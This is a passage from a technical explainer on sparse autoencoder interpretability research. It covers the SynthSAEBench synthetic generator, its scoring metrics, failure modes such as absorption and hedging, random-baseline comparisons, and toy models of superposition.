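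With independent draws and no correction, "dog" would fire in only 3.8% of samples. The correction raises this to 0.4 × 0.3125 × (1 − 0.3125/2), or 10.5%. This is slightly too high because "dog" is turned off in only half of its clashes with "bird", while the formula allows for more losses. Sometimes no correction can work, because exclusive siblings can't together fire more often than their parent. Decode Research warns that full compensation may be impossible for this kind of tree.

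Concepts can also occur together without belonging to the same tree. To imitate this, the generator needs a correlation for every pair of features, and for 16,384 features the full matrix Σ has more than 268 million entries. The generator instead uses a much smaller matrix T, with one row per feature and r columns, and defines

Σ = TTᵀ + diag(δ), where δᵢ = 1 − (Tᵢ₁² + … + Tᵢᵣ²).

We can think of each column of T as a topic that makes some features more likely to fire and others less likely. The remainder δᵢ is the part of feature i's variation that no topic accounts for, and it makes every diagonal entry of Σ equal to one. With 25 topics, T has only 409,600 entries. The generator can sample from the topics directly without computing Σ, so the work per sample grows with N × r instead of N².

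### One draw, step by step

For the five example features, let there be one topic, with a value of 0.6 for the four animal features and 0 for "French". Then δ is 0.64 for the animal features and 1 for "French", and any two animal features have a correlation of 0.36. To keep the sums simple, the directions are round numbers in three dimensions, and b is zero:

- "animal": (1, 0, 0)
- "dog": (0, 0.6, 0.8)
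- "bird": (0, 1, 0)
- "poodle": (0, −0.6, 0.8)
- "French": (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

The generator makes one activation in six steps.

1. It draws a standard normal number tₖ for each topic and another, eᵢ, for each feature, and combines them into gᵢ = Tᵢ₁t₁ + … + Tᵢᵣtᵣ + √δᵢ eᵢ. Suppose the topic's number is 1. For the animal features, gᵢ is then 0.6 + 0.8eᵢ.
2. It lets feature i fire if gᵢ is above a threshold τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − corrected rate), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Each gᵢ on its own has a standard normal distribution, so the correlations don't change how often a feature passes its threshold. "Dog" drew an eᵢ of 0, which would be below its threshold of 0.49, but the topic lifts gᵢ to 0.6 and the feature fires.
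3. It draws a strength for each firing feature, fᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ), where εᵢ is another standard normal number. The ReLU rules out negative strengths. In the example, μ is 5 for "animal" and 4 for the others, and σ is 1.
4. It applies the tree rules from the roots downwards. "Dog" and "bird" have both fired, so the generator picks one at random. Here it picks "bird" and sets "dog" to zero. "Poodle" has now lost its parent, so it becomes zero too.
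5. It multiplies each remaining child's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's mean strength. "Animal" has a strength of 6 and a mean of 5, so "bird" rises from 4.5 to 5.4. The idea is that a specific concept should be stronger when the general one is.
6. It multiplies each direction by its final strength and adds up the results.

| Feature | Specified rate | Corrected rate | Threshold τ | g | Strength drawn | Final strength |
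|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.3125 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Bird | 0.10 | 0.3125 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Poodle | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| French | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The activation is

h = 6(1, 0, 0) + 5.4(0, 1, 0) + 3(−0.6, 0, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.4, 2.4).

The SAE receives only these three numbers. The answer key contains the five directions and the final strengths, (6, 0, 5.4, 0, 3). Reading the features back with dot products would be misleading here, because "dog" is inactive but gets 5.16, almost as much as the 5.4 for "bird". This happens because five directions in three dimensions overlap heavily. The overlaps in the real benchmark are much smaller.

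Chanin and Garriga-Alonso corrected the firing rates as if features fired independently, but the topic makes "dog" more likely to fire when "animal" does. They acknowledge that the true rates therefore differ somewhat from the specified ones, but found that the correction still brought the rates much closer to their targets.

### The standard configuration

Anyone can change the generator's settings, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also released one fixed configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, on which everyone can compare SAEs.

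| Setting | Value | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 16,384 features in 768 dimensions | more concepts than dimensions |
| Average largest overlap | about 0.15 | interference from superposition |
| Specified firing rates | from 0.4 down to 0.0005 | a few common concepts and many rare ones |
| Mean strengths | from 5 for the most frequent feature down to 4 for the rarest | differences between features |
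| Trees | 128 trees with four exclusive children per parent and three levels below the root | categories and subcategories |
| Correlations | 25 random topics | concepts that occur together |
| L0 | 34 | follows from the other settings |

Each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, so the 128 trees contain 10,880. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. *SynthSAEBench* gives the trees' total as 10,884, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives 10,880, which matches the calculation above.

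The firing rates follow a Zipfian power law. Before rescaling to the range in the table, the rate of the i-th most frequent feature is proportional to 1/√i, so it halves each time i quadruples. The roots are the most frequent features, followed by their children and so on, and each level has four times as many features as the one above. To match these rates, many groups of four siblings would have to fire more often in total than their parent, which the exclusion rule makes impossible. Features in the lower levels therefore probably fire less often than specified, which would also lower the L0.

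The generator fills T with standard normal numbers multiplied by 0.1, so the correlation between two features' values of g is typically only about 0.1² × √25 = 0.05. Even so, two rare features that each fire in 1% of samples and have a correlation of 0.05 fire together about 40% more often than they would by chance, before the tree rules apply.

The interference is also moderate. With 34 active features of strength 4 to 5 and typical overlaps of 0.036, the dot product for an inactive feature is usually within about 1 of zero once the constant b is subtracted. Active features are therefore usually easy to tell from inactive ones, though with 16,384 features there are many chances for a false positive.

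Some of these settings are based on real models. The 768 dimensions and the typical length of an activation, about 28, match a layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Earlier research also supports the general idea that concept frequencies follow a power law. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had no way of knowing the right values for the number of features, the correlations and the hierarchies. They chose values that would make the task hard but manageable.

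Speed was also a reason to use 16,384 features. With that many, the generator produces 300,000 samples per second on one graphics processor, but with a million it produces only 7,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that overlaps would hardly increase with a million features, so the smaller number is a reasonable substitute for studying superposition. That argument doesn't extend to the number of rare features or the depth of the trees.

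Other choices in the generator are simplifications. Strict exclusion prevents "poodle" and "hawk" from occurring together, which suits a description of a single animal better than a whole text, where even one sentence can mention both. The directions also have no geometry beyond random overlap, so the direction for "poodle" is no closer to the direction for "dog" than to the one for "French".

Researchers can at least check whether a result depends on a particular guess. Chanin repeated some tests on three variants of the configuration: one with half the firing rates, one with 1.5 times the firing rates, and one with 2.5 times the standard deviation of the strengths. *SynthSAEBench* also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with the other settings fixed, to change the amount of superposition.

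### Scores

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. The tester then compares the trained SAE with the known features.

**Explained variance** measures reconstruction. If ĥ is the SAE's approximation of h, and E is the average over samples, it is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / (E‖h‖² − ‖E h‖²).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returns the average activation scores 0. This score doesn't use the planted features, so testers can also calculate it for a real model.

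**The mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** measures how well the SAE has recovered the planted directions. Despite its name, it compares directions, not firing patterns. The tester takes the absolute cosine similarity between every decoder column and every planted direction, then pairs each column with a different direction to maximize the total similarity. The MCC is the average similarity of these pairs.

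The pairing has to be chosen for all latents together. Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.75 with "dog" and 0.65 with "poodle", and latent B has 0.70 with "dog" and 0.10 with "poodle". Pairing A with "dog", the highest single value, would leave B with "poodle", for a total similarity of 0.85. Pairing A with "poodle" and B with "dog" gives a total of 1.35 and an MCC of 0.675. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

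The chance level for MCC is above zero because, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, even a random decoder column has a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest direction.

**Uniqueness** is the number of distinct features that are the closest match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. In the example, both latents are closest to "dog", so the uniqueness is 1/2.

**Precision, recall and F1** measure how well each latent detects the feature closest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature was active, and recall is the share of the feature's firings in which the latent also fired. F1 is their harmonic mean. If a feature fires in 100 samples and its latent in 120, and they fire together in 80, the precision is 0.67, the recall 0.80 and the F1 0.73. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

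Several latents can count as detectors for the same feature, so an SAE full of copies of one good latent could have a high average F1. Its uniqueness would be very low, so the two scores should be considered together.

F1 and MCC can also give different results, because F1 depends on when the encoder activates a latent, while MCC depends only on the decoder. Chanin found that allowing more latents to fire at once lowered F1 in most SAE designs, since the extra firings were often false positives, but MCC stayed steady or rose slightly.

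### A dictionary narrower than the truth

An SAE with 4,096 latents has too few to represent each of the 16,384 features with its own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this width because they expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has latents, and nobody knows how many more. Frequent features matter most for reconstruction, so Chanin assumes the SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones. These include the top three levels of all the trees and 1,408 of the 8,192 features in the lowest level.

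According to the benchmark's online guide, also called *SynthSAEBench*, about 25 of these 4,096 features are active in an average sample. The other nine or so active features have no latent of their own, so the natural L0 for an SAE of this width is nearer to 25 than to 34.

The missing features don't directly lower the MCC or F1, because both are averages over latents. To show what a perfect score looks like, Chanin built an oracle whose decoder contains the first 4,096 true directions and whose latents take the true strengths. Its MCC and F1 are both 1, although it omits three quarters of the features. Its explained variance is well below 1, because the nine or so active features it omits account for roughly a quarter of the variance.

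Training by reconstruction error gives an SAE a reason to depart from these true directions. Suppose it has a latent for "dog" but none for four breeds, one of which is always present when "dog" fires. Each breed is equally common and as strong as "dog", and all the directions are at right angles. The decoder column with the lowest squared error is the average of what appears when "dog" fires:

w_dog + ¼(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄).

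This vector has length √(1 + 4/16) ≈ 1.12, so its cosine similarity with the true direction for "dog" is 1/1.12, or 0.89. The latent may fire at exactly the right times, but its direction is wrong because it also includes part of the missing breeds' directions. Researchers call this mixing "feature hedging".

Chanin measured the combined effect on the standard configuration and reported it in a comment on the 2026 forum post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. He trained only a decoder, with 4,096 columns, and gave it the true strengths instead of using an encoder. The decoder reached an MCC of about 0.87, and he doubted that an SAE of this width could do better without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

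The oracle scores 1, so 0.87 is a practical limit for SAEs that learn by reconstruction, not a mathematical one. Children without latents probably explain only part of the gap. Of the 4,096 most frequent features, 1,696 have four such children. If each of these 1,696 features had a similarity of 0.89 and all the others had a similarity of 1, the MCC would still be about 0.96.

The best attainable F1 is higher. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes on the activations, using the true firings of the same 4,096 features as labels, and the probes averaged an F1 of 0.974. An MCC of 0.80 is therefore fairly close to the practical limit for an SAE of this width, but an F1 of 0.80 is far below what a linear classifier can achieve with labels.

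## What have known features shown about sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can fail even on data that suits them, where every feature is a direction and only a few are active at once. Planted features let researchers trace a failure to a particular part of the training objective, and we can work out the smallest cases by hand.

### Absorption

Take two features at right angles, "animal" and "dog", which both have strength 1 whenever they are active. "Animal" is active on 40% of inputs. "Dog" is active on 10%, and only together with "animal". An SAE with two latents can describe this data in two ways:

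| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First latent's direction | animal | animal |
| Second latent's direction | dog | animal + dog |
| Active when "animal" occurs alone (30%) | first | first |
| Active when both occur (10%) | first and second | second |
| L0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the absorbing one is sparser. Its first latent does not activate when a dog is present, so it misses a quarter of the inputs that contain an animal. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it would see only animals, label it "animal", and probably not notice that the dogs were missing.

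The basic training recipe penalises the sum of the latent values instead of L0, but this penalty also favours absorption. Decoder columns have length one, so the absorbing dictionary's second column is (animal + dog)/√2, and its latent needs a value of √2 to rebuild the activation. The average sum is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.44, compared with 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 for the faithful dictionary. The encoder can easily produce this pattern if the first latent computes ReLU(animal − dog), which is 1 for "animal" alone and 0 when both features are active.

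In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed the effect with four orthogonal features and an SAE with four latents. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features fire only when the common one did, keeping its rate at 5%. The SAE learned the absorbing solution for these two features and still recovered the other two.

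Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had little effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

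### Hedging

An SAE with too few latents makes a different mistake. In the previous section's example, a "dog" latent took on part of the directions of missing breeds. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied SAEs with a single latent and traced this mistake to the reconstruction error. In one of its cases, the parent feature is active alone on 30% of inputs and both features are active on 10%, the same rates as in the example above.

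Suppose we turn the latent's direction by an angle θ from "animal" towards "dog", and always give the latent the value that rebuilds the activation best. The squared error is then sin²θ when "animal" occurs alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both occur, so the average is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

A pure "animal" latent (θ = 0) has an error of 0.1. The lowest error is 0.070, at an angle of about 17 degrees, where the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "animal" and 0.29 with "dog". This angle adds a small error on the common activation but reduces the error on the rare activation by more. The paper's loss curves are also lowest between the two features, with or without a sparsity penalty.

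Correlation between features can cause hedging even without a hierarchy. When the missing feature was more likely to fire alongside the feature that had a latent, the latent included a positive component of the missing feature, unless the sparsity penalty was strong. When the missing feature was less likely to fire alongside it, the latent included a negative component. A stronger penalty didn't help with this, because a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the two features were independent, the latent was correct, although the decoder's constant term included some of the missing feature.

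Widening an SAE makes absorption worse but reduces hedging. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, and wider SAEs have room for more specific latents. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and is worse in narrower SAEs because they leave more features without a latent.

### The wrong number of active latents

Researchers also have to choose the L0. They often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, assuming that a lower error at the same L0 means a better SAE. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this assumption with 50 correlated features whose directions were at right angles in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 11 of the features were active. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the highest latent values across a batch of samples, so the designer can set the average L0 directly.

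With the correct L0 of 11, the SAE learned all the features. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. An SAE built from the true directions and also limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

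The animal and dog example shows why. If only 0.4 latents can be active on average, the absorbing dictionary can still reconstruct everything, while the faithful one has to drop a fifth of its firings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when the L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. In their test with five features, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it when they set the L0 to 1.8 instead of 2.

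An L0 that is too low is also harder to fix during training than one that is too high. The SAE still found the correct features when L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11.

The paper proposes a way to detect a wrong L0 without knowing the true features. Latents that mix the same features have similar decoder columns, so the average similarity between columns should be lowest at the correct L0, and in this test it was. The test suits the method well, though, because the true feature directions are at right angles and so have zero similarity.

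### Which designs recover the planted features?

*SynthSAEBench* combines all these difficulties, because its features are correlated and hierarchical and outnumber the latents four to one. It compares five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45:

- **Standard** SAEs follow the basic training recipe.
- **JumpReLU** SAEs set latent values below a learned threshold to zero.
- **BatchTopK** SAEs keep the highest values across a batch.
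- **Matryoshka** SAEs contain nested dictionaries. The first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096 must each rebuild the activation on their own.
- **Matching Pursuit** SAEs choose latents one at a time. After each choice, they subtract that latent's contribution and choose the next latent to fit what is left.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with the highest MCC (the similarity between decoder columns and true directions) and F1 (how accurately latents detect their features), but their reconstruction was poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored between the two and were similar to each other.

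The sparse autoencoders' best F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with the true labels. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each had its own threshold tuned for the highest F1, while a latent counts as firing at any value above zero. Some of the gap may come from weak false firings that a higher threshold would remove. Raising the L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

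The nested dictionaries explain much of the Matryoshka result. In the example with two latents, if the first latent must also reconstruct the activations alone, it has to fire for every animal, including the dogs that the second latent would otherwise cover. But the best direction for a single latent is a mixture, and Chanin and colleagues accordingly found that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging. Reconstruction is worse because the same latents have to work in four dictionaries at once.

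The benchmark's creators tested Matching Pursuit by reducing the number of dimensions, which made the features overlap more. Explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even as Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell. The creators concluded that it exploits chance overlaps to fit the activations. This is plausible because, after Matching Pursuit chooses its first few latents, only a small remainder is left to fit, and at least one of the thousands of columns usually points partly along it, whether or not the matching feature is active. In fewer dimensions, the best chance match is closer.

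The overall pattern stayed the same across different correlations, firing rates and hierarchy depths, except that standard SAEs had the highest MCC when the features' strengths varied very widely. Matryoshka SAEs also did worse at the lowest L0 values, where many of their latents almost never fired.

### Failure without hierarchy or correlation

Korznikov and colleagues removed every cause of failure described so far. Their features fired independently, the SAE had one latent for each feature, and its target L0 matched the true average of 20. However, they gave the 3,200 features random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions.

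The test had two versions. In the first, every feature fired in 0.625% of samples. In the second, firing rates had a long tail and ranged from about 6% down to three in a million. This is the version described earlier, in which all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. The table shows the share of planted features that each design recovered. TopK works like BatchTopK but keeps the highest values for each sample separately.

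| Design | Equal firing rates | Long-tailed firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as found if its cosine similarity to some decoder column is above 0.8. The three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance.

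The long-tailed percentages count every feature equally, although most features rarely fire. Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. If we assume they recovered only the most frequent features, the 43% that TopK recovered account for about 99% of all firings, and the 8% that the other designs recovered account for about 55%.

The test may also be unusually hard. A rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough check. If k of m features are active and their directions are known, the number of dimensions needed to tell which ones are active grows roughly as

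k ln(m/k).

| Test | Active features, k | All features, m | k ln(m/k) | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 20 | 3,200 | about 101 | 100 |
| SynthSAEBench | 34 | 16,384 | about 210 | 768 |

SynthSAEBench has almost four times as many dimensions as the formula gives, and the other test has about as many as it gives. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the method, and it treats all features as equally frequent. It can therefore suggest which test is harder, but not whether either is possible.

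In the 100-dimensional test, the dot product with a feature's direction is typically about 1 when the feature is active. For inactive features, the dot products scatter around zero with a standard deviation of almost 0.5. Even if the true directions were known, more than 50 of the 3,180 inactive features would typically have dot products as high as an active feature's, compared with almost none in SynthSAEBench.

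But TopK's success shows that the directions could be learned, at least with equal rates. By averaging over many samples, an SAE can learn a direction correctly even if it often misidentifies which features are active in a single sample. The other designs therefore failed because of their training, not because the data lacked the information. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every sample allows fewer alternative solutions. The recovery rates may not apply to less crowded data.

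They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench and scored them by the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. TopK again came first, with 0.644 at an L0 of 20 and 0.825 at an L0 of 100. Matryoshka came last, with 0.309 and 0.375. It had been the best design in the benchmark's own results, but those did not include TopK.

The two sets of results probably describe SAEs of different widths. Even a perfect dictionary with 4,096 latents would score below 0.4 on this measure, because three quarters of the features would have no latent. TopK's scores suggest these SAEs were much wider. Matryoshka may lead only when latents are scarce.

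### Trained SAEs and random baselines

The second half of the paper by Korznikov and colleagues uses activations from real language models, where the true features are unknown. They reasoned that, if a high score is evidence of learned features, a trained SAE should clearly beat one whose important parts are random. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder's directions are random and fixed, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
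- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and fixed, while its thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder's directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures: explained variance, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. In automated interpretability, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a few latents, or in this case one. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

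The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

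In their summary, they say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, but they use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline came close on all of them. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the differences for statistical significance. Across two models and several layers and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, though often by surprisingly little.

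The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A column with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point consists of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction. Training can set that second direction freely, so a column can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Among 73,728 random columns, the one closest to that feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1.

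This objection explains only part of the result. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 shrank the free part from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but sparse probing fell only to 0.637 and causal editing only to 0.681.

The paper seems to have no direct reply yet. The closest is a pair of controls in Chanin's audit of SAEBench, the usual collection of tests for SAEs on language models. One was an SAE with random encoder and decoder weights and an L0 matched to that of a trained SAE. The other was a trained SAE with its decoder columns shuffled, so each latent fired at the usual times but had the wrong direction.

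| SAE | Sparse probing (five latents) | Automated interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The fully random SAE did clearly worse on all three measures, so the parts that did learn probably explain much of the frozen baselines' success. Sparse probing and automated interpretability gave the shuffled SAE the same scores as the trained one because they don't use the decoder, so it is not surprising that an SAE with a random decoder and a trained encoder does well on them. These controls explain the high scores but don't make the tests more trustworthy, since a test that ignores the decoder can't show that the decoder's directions are right.

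Korznikov and colleagues also found that frozen versions of TopK scored close to the trained version on real activations. They took this as a sign that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the setup was simple. But by their own argument, these scores don't show whether an SAE has found the true features, so they don't show that TopK failed to find them.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses random dictionaries as a baseline to test whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same directions. With limited training, reconstruction could seem to have converged while the similarity between the SAEs' decoder columns was still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

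### Do the standard tests track the truth?

Chanin built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests to check whether a higher score means a better SAE. Chanin applied them to 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench (five designs at seven L0 values each), three degraded SAEs (two with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder), and the oracle, which has the true directions and strengths. The audit couldn't include automated interpretability or causal editing because they need real text or a real model.

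In the synthetic version of sparse probing, a classifier has to detect a planted feature, or a combination of features, from a few latents. The other two tests switch latents off:

- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of four sibling features. It then switches off the N latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the other three.
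- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data in which two features always occur together, as if every doctor were a man. It then switches off the N latents most associated with the unwanted feature and measures how much of the bias disappears.

The table shows the rank correlation between each test and the MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the SAEs in the same order as the MCC, and −1 means it ranks them in the opposite order. The sparse probing and TPP results are for features among the 4,096 most frequent.

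| Test | Smallest number of latents | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the ground truth best. For rarer features, its correlation with the MCC was close to zero with one latent and about 0.2 with 4 or 16. It should be low for these features, because the SAEs had no room to learn them. But sparse probing has trouble separating good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It also tracked F1 less well than MCC, probably because the classifier can set its own threshold and ignore weak false firings.

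TPP did not correlate with the MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents. It tracked the MCC better for features that the SAEs had no room to learn, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.75. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to the mixing of features and doesn't measure quality directly.

SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at its usual setting of 10 latents, where it otherwise looks acceptable. This may be because the oracle represents the unwanted feature with one latent, so switching off ten also removes nine that represent something else, and some of these may help the classifier. The effect would be stronger with 500 latents, where SCR tended to rank better SAEs lower.

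For the three variants of the generator, Chanin trained five new SAEs each. These are the correlations with the MCC among trained SAEs, using 10 latents for SCR and 16 for sparse probing:

| Generator | Trained SAEs | SCR | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| More variable strengths | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Firing rates halved | 5 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Firing rates 1.5 times as high | 5 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

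Chanin counts the swing from 0.90 to −0.10 as further evidence against SCR, but a large part of it could be chance. There were only five SAEs, and the correlation between a random ranking of five SAEs and the true ranking has a standard deviation of 0.5. Sparse probing, which the audit recommends, varied just as much, from 0.00 to 1.00. The audit attributes sparse probing's 0.00 to an irregular relationship between MCC and L0 in that variant, and a similar irregularity might affect SCR.

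Stronger evidence against SCR comes from the oracle's low rank, the negative correlations across 35 SAEs, and the results from SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma 2 2B. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP scores for Chanin's SAEs fell during training, which would mean that training made them worse. With 10 switched off, SCR still fell for two of the four. The audit recommends that researchers stop using both tests to compare SAEs.

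## What do networks learn from data with known hidden structure?

Artificial activations are generated without a network, so they cannot show how a network would arrange features itself. To study this, researchers can train a network on data whose structure they chose and then examine its internals. They know the structure of the data exactly, but they still have to work out what the network learned from it.

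### Polygons in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues, whose pentagon of five features appeared at the start, used about the simplest network that can show superposition. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per planted feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

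x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by the importance the designer gave each feature.

Without the ReLU, the network represents only the m most important features. With it, the network can represent more, because the ReLU removes negative interference, as in the earlier example with three directions. A negative b can cancel small positive interference, but it also lowers the reading of a feature when it is active. Training therefore pushes the directions apart. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel each other would spread out on a sphere. The solutions are often regular shapes.

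To detect such shapes in larger networks, they calculated how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i. For three directions 120 degrees apart, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so D is 2/3. Other shapes have their own fractions:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
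| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values of D clustered at these fractions. The networks had divided the space into small perpendicular subspaces, each containing one such shape, so features in different subspaces did not interfere.

The shapes are regular because the planted features are all alike. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a plane rarer, the pentagon at first became distorted. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Correlations between features also affected their directions. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there was not,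 and they merged into one direction when space was very short. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions.

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part a peculiarity of their model. For the two-dimensional pictures, they also trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss, so the pictures show the best result rather than a typical one.

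### What later work added to the toy model

Mathematicians have since worked out when such a network can succeed. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, simplified the task: every feature is either 0 or 1, and the network only has to identify which ones are active. Good directions for this task resemble an equiangular tight frame, a set of vectors of length one in which every pair has the same absolute dot product. For n vectors in d dimensions, that value is

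√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))),

and no other arrangement has a smaller largest overlap. For three directions in a plane the formula gives 0.5, which is what the triangle has. The pentagon is not such a frame, since its neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and the others −0.81.

With suitable directions, the network identifies almost every randomly drawn set of active features as long as their expected number is at most on the order of d/log n. It can identify every possible set only if the number of active features is at most on the order of √d, so a hundred times as many dimensions raise this limit only tenfold. A network can therefore work well on typical inputs and still fail on particular combinations of features.

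Part of this limit comes from how the features are read. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the activation's width is nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation can work with a width roughly proportional to that number.

Most of these experiments planted independent features, whereas words in real text are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) kept the toy network but took the features from real text. Each sample records which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia, so the features are known and have the same correlations as in real language.

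After the network was trained on 1.6 million samples, its feature directions no longer looked like polygons with the features pushed apart from one another. Related words clustered together, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

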